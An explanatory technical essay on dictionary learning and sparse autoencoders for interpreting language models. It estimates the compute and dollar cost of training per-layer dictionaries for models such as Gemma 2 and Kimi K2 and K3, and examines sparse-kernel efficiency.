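# Dictionary learning algorithms and the cost of interpreting frontier language models

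## Dictionary learning and what it means to decompose a language model

Dictionary learning methods describe each item in a data set as a weighted sum of a few elements, which they learn from the data. Neuroscientists and signal processing researchers have used them since the 1990s, mostly on images and sound. More recently, researchers have applied them to large language models, hoping to convert the long lists of numbers inside a model into something a person can read. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes. The work is expensive. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used 40 billion tokens of text to learn 16 million elements from GPT-4, and these covered only one point in one layer.

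### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of d numbers and passes that vector through L layers. In the standard design, the transformer, each layer has an attention block, which moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which then transforms each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the token's vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total, which is the original vector plus everything added so far, the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a prediction of the next token.

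An activation is the vector a model computes for one token at one point in the network. Researchers usually read activations at one of three sites, the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream. Reading T tokens of text at one site gives T activations, each of width d, which ranges from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

The residual stream is crowded. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons (individual units) as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream carries the output of about 100 neurons for every dimension.

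### Why single neurons are hard to read

Interpreting a network one neuron at a time mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to be especially meaningful, because one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate the weights that read from it and write to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour.

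The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed using very small networks. On this view, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space, and a network can represent more features than that space has dimensions. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other, because when one is active, the others appear faintly active too. If most features are absent from most inputs, this interference is rare, and the benefit of representing more features outweighs it.

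In their central experiment, they trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

It is not settled how far this carries over to real models. Polysemantic neurons alone do not establish superposition, since they also occur when features are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues found another cause by training models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition. The neurons were still polysemantic, because a neuron that covers two features ambiguously can lead to better predictions than one that covers a single feature cleanly. According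 to a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. The survey also describes concepts that may not be single directions, such as the days of the week, which appear to lie on a circle.

Decomposing a model into directions assumes that each of its activations is a sum of a few directions from a large set. Dictionary learning produces a dictionary whether or not that assumption is true, so it helps to distinguish latents from features. A latent is an entry in a learned dictionary, and a feature is the thing in the model that the latent may or may not capture.

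### The problem and its two halves

Put the T activations side by side as the columns of a matrix Y, with d rows. The aim is to find a dictionary D, whose m columns are the latents, and a matrix X of sparse codes, whose column $x_t$ lists which latents are active on token t and how strongly. In the form that Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, use, the problem is

$$\min_{D,\,X}\ \|Y-DX\|_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d_i\|_2=1,\quad \|x_t\|_0\le k.$$

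The first expression is the squared error, summed over every entry of every activation. Expressed as a share of the variance in the activations, it is called the reconstruction error. Under the constraints, each latent has length one and each code has at most k nonzero entries. Usually m is much larger than d, and the ratio m/d is called the expansion factor.

The unit-length constraint rules out solutions that differ only in scale, such as one that doubles a latent and halves its strengths. Without the limit on k, the problem has infinitely many solutions, and almost any large enough set of directions would reproduce the data perfectly without explaining it.

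Solving for D and X together is hard, but the problem splits into two subproblems.

1. **Finding the codes.** Hold D fixed and find the best sparse code for each activation. Every token is a separate problem, so the work parallelises well, but each one is a search over subsets. With 16,384 latents and k = 20 there are about $10^{66}$ subsets to choose from. The exact problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time, so practical methods approximate.

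2. **Updating the dictionary.** Hold the codes fixed and move the latents to reduce the error. This is close to ordinary least squares and much better behaved.

Classical algorithms alternate between finding the codes and updating the dictionary until the error stops falling. *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (Mairal, Bach and colleagues, 2009) replaces the hard limit k with a penalty on the total strength of the code. Each half of the problem is then convex and has no false minima, though the joint problem still does. Mairal and colleagues also observe that finding the codes takes up most of the computation in each round.

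Let μ be the largest overlap (inner product, ignoring sign) between any two latents, and let k be the number of latents active in a code. By a standard result that Valentin and colleagues quote, efficient algorithms are guaranteed to recover the right code if $k<\tfrac12(1+1/\mu)$. When latents greatly outnumber dimensions, μ cannot be much below $1/\sqrt d$. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with d = 2,304, that allows k of at most 24 even for an ideally spread dictionary. Valentin and colleagues test k of 20, 40 and 80, so the guarantee covers at most the smallest of these. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so recovery may still work at larger k.

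### A dictionary small enough to work by hand

Take d = 2 and three latents spaced 120° apart: $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(-0.5,\,0.87)$ and $d_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$. Let k = 1, and allow only positive strengths.

Suppose the first activation is (2, 0.2). Its inner products with the three latents are 2, −0.83 and −1.17, so the best code is latent 1 at strength 2. The reconstruction is (2, 0), and the squared error is 0.04. The best code for a second activation, (1, 0.4), is also latent 1, at strength 1, with a squared error of 0.16. The total squared error is 0.20.

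The next step holds those codes fixed and updates the dictionary. The best new direction for latent 1 is the sum of the activations weighted by their strengths, 2·(2, 0.2) + 1·(1, 0.4) = (5, 0.8), scaled back to length one. This is roughly (0.99, 0.16), a small tilt upwards. The tilt reduces the error to 0.073, and recomputing the strengths with the new direction reduces it to 0.070. Training a real dictionary repeats these two steps with millions of latents and billions of activations.

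With the same three original latents, a good reconstruction can also mislead. If latents 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), the opposite of latent 3. With k = 1 and positive strengths, the best code misses three quarters of the squared length. If negative strengths were allowed, latent 3 at strength −1 would reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the explanation would be wrong because the active latents were 1 and 2.

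### From image patches to language models

Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced sparse coding in 1996, in work on natural images and the visual cortex. Image-processing researchers used it to remove noise and fill in missing regions, and Mairal and colleagues restored a damaged 12-megapixel photograph this way. The problems were small by present standards. A typical case in their paper has patches of 10 by 10 pixels (d = 100), 200 dictionary elements with about ten active, and 100,000 or more training patches. After *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared, a team at Conjecture, an AI company, built synthetic activations from known directions and found, to their slight surprise, that a very simple network recovered those directions. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, applied the same kind of network to a real one-layer language model. They trained dictionaries of up to 131,072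 latents on 8 billion activations from a site 512 neurons wide.

### Sparse autoencoders

The simple network is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It has an encoder, which computes the sparse code z of an activation y, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the code:

$$z=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(y-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat y=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b.$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary. The vectors b and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets, and σ is the rule that makes most of the code zero. Three rules are common, written here for the encoder's raw scores a:

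- **ReLU** keeps positive scores and zeroes the rest: $\sigma(a)=\max(a,0)$.
- **TopK** keeps the k largest scores and zeroes the rest.
- **JumpReLU** keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold θ, which the SAE learns separately for each latent.

ReLU does not make a code sparse enough by itself, so Bricken and colleagues add a penalty on the total strength of the code. This penalty also shrinks the strengths of latents that ought to be active. TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted, fixes the number of active latents directly and needs no such penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU and penalises the number of active latents instead of their strength, so the number can vary from token to token.

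An SAE trains its encoder and decoder together by gradient descent instead of alternating between the two subproblems. Coding a new activation then takes one pass through the encoder, with no search. This is fast, but it can miss active latents. Suppose that, of the three original latents above, latent 1 is active at strength 2 and latent 2 at strength 0.5. An encoder that takes inner products and applies ReLU gets scores of 1.75, −0.5 and −1.25 before the ReLU, which sets the negative scores to zero, so it misses latent 2. A search over pairs of latents with positive strengths finds the exact answer. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that when two or more latents can be active and there are more latents than dimensions, no encoder of this one-step form recovers every sparse code, even where the codes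 are recoverable in principle.

### Two reasons for setting the classical algorithms aside

Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods but chose SAEs for two reasons. First, SAEs train readily on very large data sets, which the team thought necessary to capture the features of a model trained on a large and varied corpus. Second, the team worried that iterative methods might be "too strong", recovering features from the activations that the model itself cannot access. A network does not solve an NP-hard problem between one layer and the next. An SAE's encoder closely resembles an MLP block, so it should have about the same power to separate features.

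Both reasons can be tested empirically. One way to test the first is to try to make a classical algorithm scale, as Valentin and colleagues did with K-SVD, an alternating method from 2006. Their modified version learned 4,096 latents from 2.6 million Gemma-2-2B activations in about eight minutes, compared with an estimated 30 days for the unmodified algorithm. The results were competitive with SAEs on most of the benchmark metrics they used. This weakens the first reason but doesn't refute it, because Bricken and colleagues used about 3,000 times as many activations.

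Testing the second reason requires an intervention. This means changing the strengths of latents that only a stronger method finds, inside the running model, and checking whether the output changes as each latent's meaning predicts. If the model cannot use these latents, the output should change little. Shi and colleagues trace the "too strong" argument into a later SAE paper and note that it left the empirical test open. O'Neill and colleagues provide indirect evidence against the argument, having found that more powerful encoders gave more interpretable latents on GPT-2. But a latent can be easy to describe and still play no part in what the model does. The argument is also weaker than it seems, because the classical methods in actual use do not solve the NP-hard problem either. Like SAEs, they approximate it, but with more computation per token. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025)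 suggests the opposite problem, that weak encoders may be one reason why SAEs trained on the same model find different features.

### Six FLOPs per parameter per token

To judge whether any of this is expensive, one needs something to compare it with, and the natural comparison is the cost of pretraining the model, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the standard rule. On the way forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two FLOPs. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, costs about twice as much, because it needs gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer. The total is six:

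$$\text{pretraining compute}\approx 6\times\text{parameters}\times\text{tokens}.$$

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens thus takes about $6\times10^{22}$ FLOPs. The rule leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, which *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, puts at typically under 10% of the total for the models it covers. That paper also counts only the parameters that are active for a given token, which matters a great deal for mixture-of-experts models because they send each token through a small fraction of their weights.

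## What it costs to train dictionaries for every layer of a frontier model

The 16 million latents that Gao and colleagues learned from GPT-4 describe activations at one point in one layer. Some uses need dictionaries for many layers. Circuit analysis, for example, traces how latents in one layer activate latents in later ones, so it needs a dictionary at every layer it traces through. The six-FLOP rule is enough to estimate the compute needed to train these dictionaries, because an SAE is itself a small neural network.

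### Counting the FLOPs in one SAE

A dense SAE is one that uses every entry of both weight matrices for every token. Its encoder has dm weights and its decoder has another dm, which makes 2dm parameters. At six FLOPs per parameter per token, training on T tokens costs

$$\text{SAE training compute}\approx 12\,d\,m\,T.$$

The rest of the computation is small. The offsets add only about one number per latent, and the optimiser, which adjusts the weights, runs once per batch, so its computation is spread over thousands of tokens.

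The factor of twelve is slightly too high. Multiplying a vector by a d-by-m matrix takes 2dm FLOPs. The forward pass does this twice, once to encode and once to decode. The backward pass needs three more products of the same size, two for the gradients of the matrices and one to carry the error from the reconstruction back to the code. That makes 10dm per token. The six-FLOP rule also counts a sixth product, which would carry the error back to the activation itself, but SAE training doesn't need it because the language model isn't being updated. We keep the twelve so that dictionaries and pretraining are counted by the same rule. Programs that exploit the zeros in the SAE's code can skip much of this work, so 12dmT is the FLOP count without that optimization.

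### Two checks against Gemma Scope

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes a suite of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models, and gives enough detail to test the formula.

They report that one batch for an SAE with 131,072 latents took 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips (Google's own AI processors), at a utilisation of about 50.8%. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. A batch is 4,096 activations, and Gemma 2 9B has d = 3,584, so the formula gives

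$$12\times3{,}584\times131{,}072\times4{,}096\approx2.3\times10^{13}\ \text{FLOPs}.$$

Doing that in 45 milliseconds takes 64 trillion FLOPs per second on each chip. A TPUv3 peaks at about 123 trillion, so the implied utilisation is 52%, close to the reported figure. This assumes the timing comes from the 9B model. The width of the 2B model would give only 33%.

The suite's total compute is a broader test. Lieberum and colleagues put it at over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. Training GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens took about 3.1×10²³ FLOPs, and a fifth of that is 6.3×10²². The suite has SAEs at three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and in a few layers of the 27B model and an instruction-tuned version of the 9B model. SAEs with 16,384 latents were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with about a million on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. Applying 12dmT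 to each SAE gives the following.

| Part of the suite | Dictionaries | FLOPs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, every layer and site, 131,072 latents | 126 | 6.0×10²¹ | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B, three layers each, 1,048,576 latents | 6 | 3.6×10²¹ | 30% |
| Gemma 2 2B, every layer and site, 65,536 latents | 78 | 1.1×10²¹ | 9% |
| Everything else | 247 | 1.4×10²¹ | 12% |
| Total | 457 | 1.2×10²² | |

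These figures count one dictionary for each combination of model, layer, site and width. Lieberum and colleagues trained several for each, with different numbers of active latents, and released over 2,000, or roughly five per combination. Five times the total is 6.0×10²² FLOPs, which is 19% of GPT-3's training compute. Runs they did not release could account for the small shortfall. Google pretrained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 4.4×10²³ FLOPs, so training the suite took around 14% as much compute as pretraining the larger of the two models it covers in full.

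Six of the 457 dictionaries account for 30% of the compute. Training a million-latent SAE on the 9B model takes about 400 times as much compute as training a 16,384-latent SAE on the 2B model.

### The ratio to pretraining

For a dense transformer, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, there is a convenient shortcut. A standard layer has four d-by-d matrices in its attention block and two d-by-4d matrices in its MLP, or 12d² parameters in total. Pretraining L such layers on $T_{\text{pre}}$ tokens therefore costs $72\,d^2L\,T_{\text{pre}}$. A set of SAEs at one site per layer costs $12\,dmL\,T$. Dividing the second by the first gives

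$$\frac{\text{cost of the dictionaries}}{\text{cost of pretraining}}\approx\frac{m/d}{6}\times\frac{T}{T_{\text{pre}}}.$$

With an expansion factor of 32 and one SAE training token for every thousand pretraining tokens, training the dictionaries takes about 0.5% as much compute as training the model. This fraction doesn't depend separately on the model's width or number of layers, so it stays the same as models grow, provided that the number of latents a model needs grows no faster than its width.

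The first factor compares the compute needed to train the SAE and the layer on one token. The two are equal at an expansion factor of 6. Most published SAEs have larger expansion factors, so they need more compute per token than the layer does. They take less compute overall than the model only because they are trained on a tiny fraction of its training text.

For mixture-of-experts models, which divide each layer's MLP into many separate blocks called experts, the compute for an SAE has to be calculated directly. It depends on the model's width, while pretraining compute depends on the active parameters, and a designer can change one without the other. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite from Alibaba's Qwen Team, reports that the dense model Qwen3-1.7B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B both have a width of 2,048. An SAE of a given size therefore needs the same compute per layer and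 per token on either model, although Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 18 times as many parameters.

### A trillion-parameter reference model

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, makes a good reference model because its technical report gives every number the calculation needs. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), by the company's Kimi Team, the model has 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion are active for any one token. Nearly all its layers have 384 experts, and each token passes through eight of them plus one that every token shares. The team pretrained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so

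$$6\times(32.6\times10^{9})\times(15.5\times10^{12})\approx3.0\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOPs}.$$

Using total parameters instead of active ones would make the figure 32 times too high, so any set of dictionaries would seem to need 32 times less compute by comparison.

How much it costs to decompose this model depends on how thorough the decomposition should be. Three targets cover the range.

The basic target is one dictionary per layer, on the residual stream, with 131,072 latents and trained on 3 billion tokens. Its expansion factor is 18, which is typical of the suites released for small models. The wide target uses Gemma Scope's largest setting, 1,048,576 latents and 16 billion tokens, at all three sites in every layer. The near-complete target covers one site per layer with a billion latents and a trillion tokens, which is a guess at what it would take to include nearly all the features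 the model uses.

Training a single dictionary in the basic target takes 12 × 7,168 × 131,072 × 3 billion, or about 3.4×10¹⁹ FLOPs, and the target has 61 dictionaries. The table below shows the results of the same calculation for the other targets.

| Target | Dictionaries | Latents in each | Tokens | FLOPs | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 61 | 131,072 | 3 billion | 2.1×10²¹ | 0.07% |
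| Wide | 183 | 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 2.6×10²³ | 9% |
| Near-complete | 61 | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 5.2×10²⁷ | 1,700 times |

Pretraining Kimi K2 takes about 3.2 billion FLOPs per token for each layer. Per token, training the basic dictionary for a layer takes 3.5 times as much compute, the three wide dictionaries together take 84 times as much, and the near-complete dictionary takes about 27,000 times as much. The basic and wide targets still take less total compute than pretraining because the basic target uses one token for every 5,200 used in pretraining, and the wide target uses one for every 970.

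The wide target assumes that all three sites are 7,168 wide, which is true if one reads the attention output after its final projection. Lieberum and colleagues read it before that projection, where the outputs of the separate attention heads are concatenated. Kimi K2 has 64 heads that each output 128 numbers, so the site would be 8,192 wide, which would add about 5% to the cost of the wide target.

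### Why a billion latents need a trillion tokens

The near-complete target takes about 2.5 million times as much compute as the basic one. The extra latents multiply the compute by about 7,600, and the extra tokens multiply it by about 330. Training a billion latents on 16 billion tokens would take much less compute, but most of the latents would be trained on too little data.

A latent learns almost entirely from the tokens on which it is active. On every other token its strength is zero, so it contributes nothing to the reconstruction and the error says nothing about how to improve its direction. If k latents are active per token, T tokens produce kT firings, which m latents have to share. The average number of firings per latent is therefore

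$$\frac{kT}{m}.$$

With k = 100, the average number of firings is 2.3 million for the basic target, 1.5 million for the wide target and 100,000 for the near-complete target. By this measure, a trillion tokens is somewhat low. The GPT-4 dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained would have averaged about 240,000 firings at the same k.

Rare latents also get much less data than the average latent. If a latent's frequency were inversely proportional to its rank, as a word's roughly is, the rarest latent in the near-complete dictionary would fire about 5,000 times in a trillion tokens. In 16 billion tokens, it would fire about 75 times, scattered over 4 million batches, which is very little data for learning a direction with 7,168 coordinates.

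In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) found that some latents did not become active until halfway through training when k was fixed from the beginning. To address this, they started with as many active latents as the activation has dimensions, then reduced the number to k over the first tenth of training.

If each latent needs f firings on average, then T = fm/k, and the cost of one dictionary becomes

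$$12\,d\,m\,T=\frac{12\,d\,f\,m^2}{k}.$$

At a fixed number of firings per latent, doubling the dictionary's size quadruples the training cost. This is the main reason for the cost gap between the wide and near-complete targets.

It is not clear what f should be. Lieberum and colleagues let it fall as their dictionaries grew. Their largest SAEs have 64 times as many latents as their smallest but were trained on only four times as many tokens, so the average number of firings at a given k falls by a factor of 16. This may reflect their budget more than how much data a latent needs. If the near-complete target had to match the wide target's 1.5 million firings, it would need 15 trillion tokens, almost as many as Kimi K2 was pretrained on, and cost about 26,000 times as much as pretraining. If 10,000 firings were enough, it would need 100 billion tokens and cost about 170 times as much as pretraining.

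### GPU-hours and dollars

Epoch AI, a research organisation, converts FLOPs into dollars to estimate what AI companies spent on their final training runs. Doing the same for dictionaries requires a chip speed, a utilisation rate and a price. The Kimi Team trained on Nvidia H800 GPUs, whose peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic is about 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second. At an assumed 40% utilisation, somewhat below what Lieberum and colleagues achieved, one GPU does about 1.44×10¹⁸ FLOPs in an hour. The assumed price is $2 per GPU-hour, and all the dollar figures scale directly with it.

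On these assumptions, pretraining Kimi K2 takes 2.1 million GPU-hours and costs $4.2 million. The basic target takes about 1,400 GPU-hours and costs about $2,900. The wide target takes 183,000 GPU-hours and costs about $370,000. The near-complete target takes 3.6 billion GPU-hours, or a little over four years on 100,000 GPUs, and costs $7.3 billion.

A university group could afford the basic target, and a company that trains models of this size could afford the wide one. These prices cover only the computation for training the dictionaries, not running Kimi K2 to collect the activations, storing them, or labelling the latents.

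The assumed utilisation could also be too high for both the smallest and the largest dictionaries. Lieberum and colleagues found that with small SAEs, moving activations onto the chips took longer than the training step itself. Each near-complete dictionary would have 14 trillion parameters, about 14 times as many as Kimi K2, and splitting it across thousands of chips would add communication overhead that the estimate ignores.

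### One run is rarely enough

The three targets assume one training run per dictionary, but researchers repeat runs, mostly because they don't know in advance how many latents should be active. A TopK SAE needs a separate run for each k, and a JumpReLU SAE needs one for each strength of the sparsity penalty. Lieberum and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality, which is a good reason to release several SAEs and let users choose.

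Each extra sparsity level adds the full cost again. With five levels, as in Gemma Scope, the cost of the wide target rises from 9% to 44% of the cost of pretraining, or about $1.8 million. The cost of the basic target rises to only 0.3%.

Extra widths add much less compute, because the widest dictionary accounts for most of the total. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of seven widths for the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, doubling from 16,384 to 1,048,576. At each sparsity level, training all seven took only about 1.5 times as much compute as training the widest alone.

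*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with two widths (about 16,000 and 256,000 latents) and two sparsity levels. It also trained transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, at the same widths and sparsity levels, both with and without an extra linear connection from input to output. Each layer therefore has 12 SAEs and 8 transcoders. Training all 20 on the same number of tokens would take about 10.6 times the compute of training one of the larger SAEs. Training the same set for every layer of Kimi K2, with 8 billion tokens per dictionary, would take about 1.2×10²³ FLOPs, or 4% of the model's pretraining compute.

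### The wide target on Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released a much larger successor in July 2026. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and 93 layers. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that the width is still 7,168.

Training a dictionary for each of three sites in all 93 layers would take 4.0×10²³ FLOPs and cost about $560,000 for the 279 dictionaries. That is about 50% more than for Kimi K2. The whole increase comes from the additional layers, even though the model also has nearly three times as many total parameters.

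The wide target probably takes a smaller share of pretraining compute on Kimi K3 than on Kimi K2. Kimi K3 uses 3.2 times as many FLOPs per training token. Its model card does not give the number of pretraining tokens, but if it was 15.5 trillion, as for Kimi K2, the wide target would take 4.2% as much compute as pretraining. With 30 trillion tokens, it would take 2.2%. The shortcut for dense models would have given 7.6% at 15.5 trillion tokens, nearly twice the direct figure. The shortcut works fairly well on Kimi K2 because that model has about 10d² active parameters per layer, close to the 12d² of a standard dense transformer, while Kimi K3 has about 22d².

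Reading the attention output before its projection changes the cost more on this model. The configuration in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* has 96 attention heads with 128 dimensions each, so the output there would be 12,288 wide and would raise the cost of the wide target by 24%.

The design also makes it harder to say what the residual stream is. In a standard transformer, every layer reads the same running total. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Kimi K3 replaces that total with attention residuals, which combine the outputs of earlier layers using learned scores. Neurohive reports that the model groups its layers into eight blocks, adds up the outputs within each block, and applies the scores between blocks. A dictionary could describe either the sum within a block or the mixture that a layer receives. Both have width 7,168, so the cost is the same, but the latents might differ.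 Raschka's notes on Kimi K3.1 Pro, the November 2026 update, describe changes to 24 of the attention layers but none to the number of layers, so the estimate should apply to that model too.

### What the released suites cover

Several groups have released dictionaries for every layer of a model, all for models much smaller than Kimi K2. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the newer suites, Qwen3-Instruct SAE, which was trained on instruction-following models.

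| Suite | Models | Layers and sites | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; parts of 27B | Every layer of 2B and 9B, three sites | 16,384 to 131,072; up to 1,048,576 at a few layers |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | All 32 layers, three sites plus transcoders | About 32,000 and 128,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Every layer, three sites plus transcoders | About 16,000 and 256,000; up to a million at four layers |
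| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, up to 35B | Every layer, residual stream only | About 32,000 to 128,000 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B; part of 8B | Every layer of 1.7B and 4B, three sites | 16,000 and 65,000 on the 1.7B model |

The suites allocate their compute differently. Llama Scope concentrates on a single model, with 256 dictionaries at 128 positions. *Qwen-Scope* covers more models but only one site, with 544 SAEs in 14 groups. It includes an additional set for the mixture-of-experts models with an expansion factor of 64, compared with 16 elsewhere, to capture finer distinctions. Gemma Scope 2 has the broadest coverage and also includes a version of each dictionary for the instruction-following model. McDougall and colleagues made these versions by continuing to train the existing dictionaries, which takes less compute than starting again.

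None of the suites has a million latents at every layer. In both Gemma suites, dictionaries of that size cover only the residual stream, at three or four layers of each model. The compute required may explain this. By the formula, applying the wide target to Gemma 2 9B would take 9.5×10²² FLOPs for a single sparsity level, which is more than all of Gemma Scope took and about a fifth of the compute used to pretrain the 9B model. With the number of latents fixed, decomposing a smaller model takes more compute relative to its pretraining, because the pretraining took so much less.

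The largest model in the table has 35 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as Kimi K2. The compute required for the basic target does not explain that gap. He, Wang and colleagues call complete suites highly resource-intensive. They trained theirs on 14 Nvidia H20 GPUs and stopped after the first nine layers of the 8B model. At 40% of the H20's peak speed of about 148 trillion FLOPs per second, the same 14 GPUs could do all the dictionary training for the basic target on Kimi K2 in about a month.

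## Sparse computation, low precision and memory

The 12dmT formula counts an SAE's training compute as if every latent took part in every calculation. Only about 100 latents are active on a given token, so most of the arithmetic in a training step multiplies by zero or computes gradients that have no effect. Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips this work, and they report that their largest dictionaries would not have been feasible without their systems improvements. The saving is limited because one part of the step needs every latent.

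### One training step, product by product

Four of the five matrix products in a training step can skip inactive latents.

1. The encoder computes a score for each of the m latents. The program cannot skip any of them, because it doesn't know which latents are active until it has the scores.
2. The decoder rebuilds the activation. The program can read the k active columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and ignore the rest.
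3. The gradient for the decoder weights multiplies the error in each coordinate by the strength of each latent. It is zero for every inactive latent.
4. The gradient for the code measures how each latent's strength affects the error. The activation rule holds inactive latents at zero, so only k of the m entries matter.
5. The gradient for the encoder weights multiplies those k entries by the input, so it is also zero for inactive latents.

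The last four products therefore cost 2dk each instead of 2dm, and the saving is

$$\frac{10\,dm}{2\,dm+8\,dk}=\frac{5}{1+4k/m}.$$

With k = 100 and the basic target's 131,072 latents, this comes to 4.98. Gao and colleagues give the ceiling as six because they also count the gradient passed back through the encoder to the offset b. Computing that gradient token by token would take another 2dm operations. Instead, they sum the gradients of the scores over the whole batch and multiply by the encoder weights once.

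The 12dmT formula also includes six products, so a fully sparse step takes a sixth of the compute the formula gives. The basic target falls from 2.1×10²¹ to 3.4×10²⁰ FLOPs. The wide target falls from 9% of Kimi K2's pretraining compute to 1.5%, and the near-complete target falls from 1,700 times that compute to about 290 times. Over 99% of the remaining arithmetic is the encoder forward pass, so further savings have to come from computing fewer scores per token or training on fewer tokens.

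### Why the time saved is smaller

Gao and colleagues use two main kernels (small GPU programs). One multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one, and is used for the decoder forward pass and both weight gradients. The other multiplies two dense matrices but computes only selected entries of the result, and is used for the gradient of the code. They don't report timings for the kernels alone, but they say a naive implementation can be an order of magnitude slower at the largest scales. That is more than the sixfold ceiling, so some of the gain presumably comes from using less memory and communicating less between chips.

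Sparse arithmetic is slow because GPUs calculate much faster than they read memory. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit FLOPs per second but read only about 3.35×10¹² bytes per second, so it must do roughly 300 FLOPs for each byte it reads to run at full speed. A dense product easily reaches this ratio because it uses each weight for thousands of tokens. A sparse product may read a latent's weights for just one token and do one multiplication and one addition for each two-byte weight, which is one FLOP per byte. In the worst case, a sparse FLOP therefore takes about 300 times as long as a dense one.

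*CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports measured break-even points for sparse decoding. At expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32, its sparse decoder is faster than the dense one only when fewer than about 20, 50 and 100 latents are active, respectively, or about three per unit of expansion factor. If the same rule held for SAEs on Kimi K2, the break-even point for the basic target would be about 55, so sparse decoding with k = 100 would be slower than dense decoding. For the wide target the break-even point would be about 450, and if all four sparse products sped up accordingly, the whole step would be about 2.6 times faster, roughly half the speedup that the FLOP count suggests. Better kernels could do more, but sparse computation clearly helps most with the large, expensive dictionaries.

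Timings from a large cluster show a similar gap. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. Each layer's latents write to that layer and all later ones, so there are 666 decoder matrices but only 36 encoder matrices. Skipping inactive latents throughout could in principle remove about 98% of the arithmetic, but the time per step on 128 GPUs fell only from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds, a 2.9-fold speedup. Dividing the decoder among the GPUs differently gave a 1.9-fold speedup even with dense multiplication, and the sparse kernel contributed the remaining factor of about 1.6.

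The optimiser also takes up a larger share of each training step once the rest of the step is faster. Adam, the standard optimiser for SAEs, updates every weight once per batch, however few latents were active. For a wide-target dictionary, reading and writing the numbers needed for this update takes at least 45 milliseconds, even in the compact formats described below. By comparison, the encoder forward pass for 4,096 tokens would take about 150 milliseconds at 40% utilisation. Larger batches spread the optimiser's time over more tokens, and Gao and colleagues use 131,072 tokens per batch in most of their experiments.

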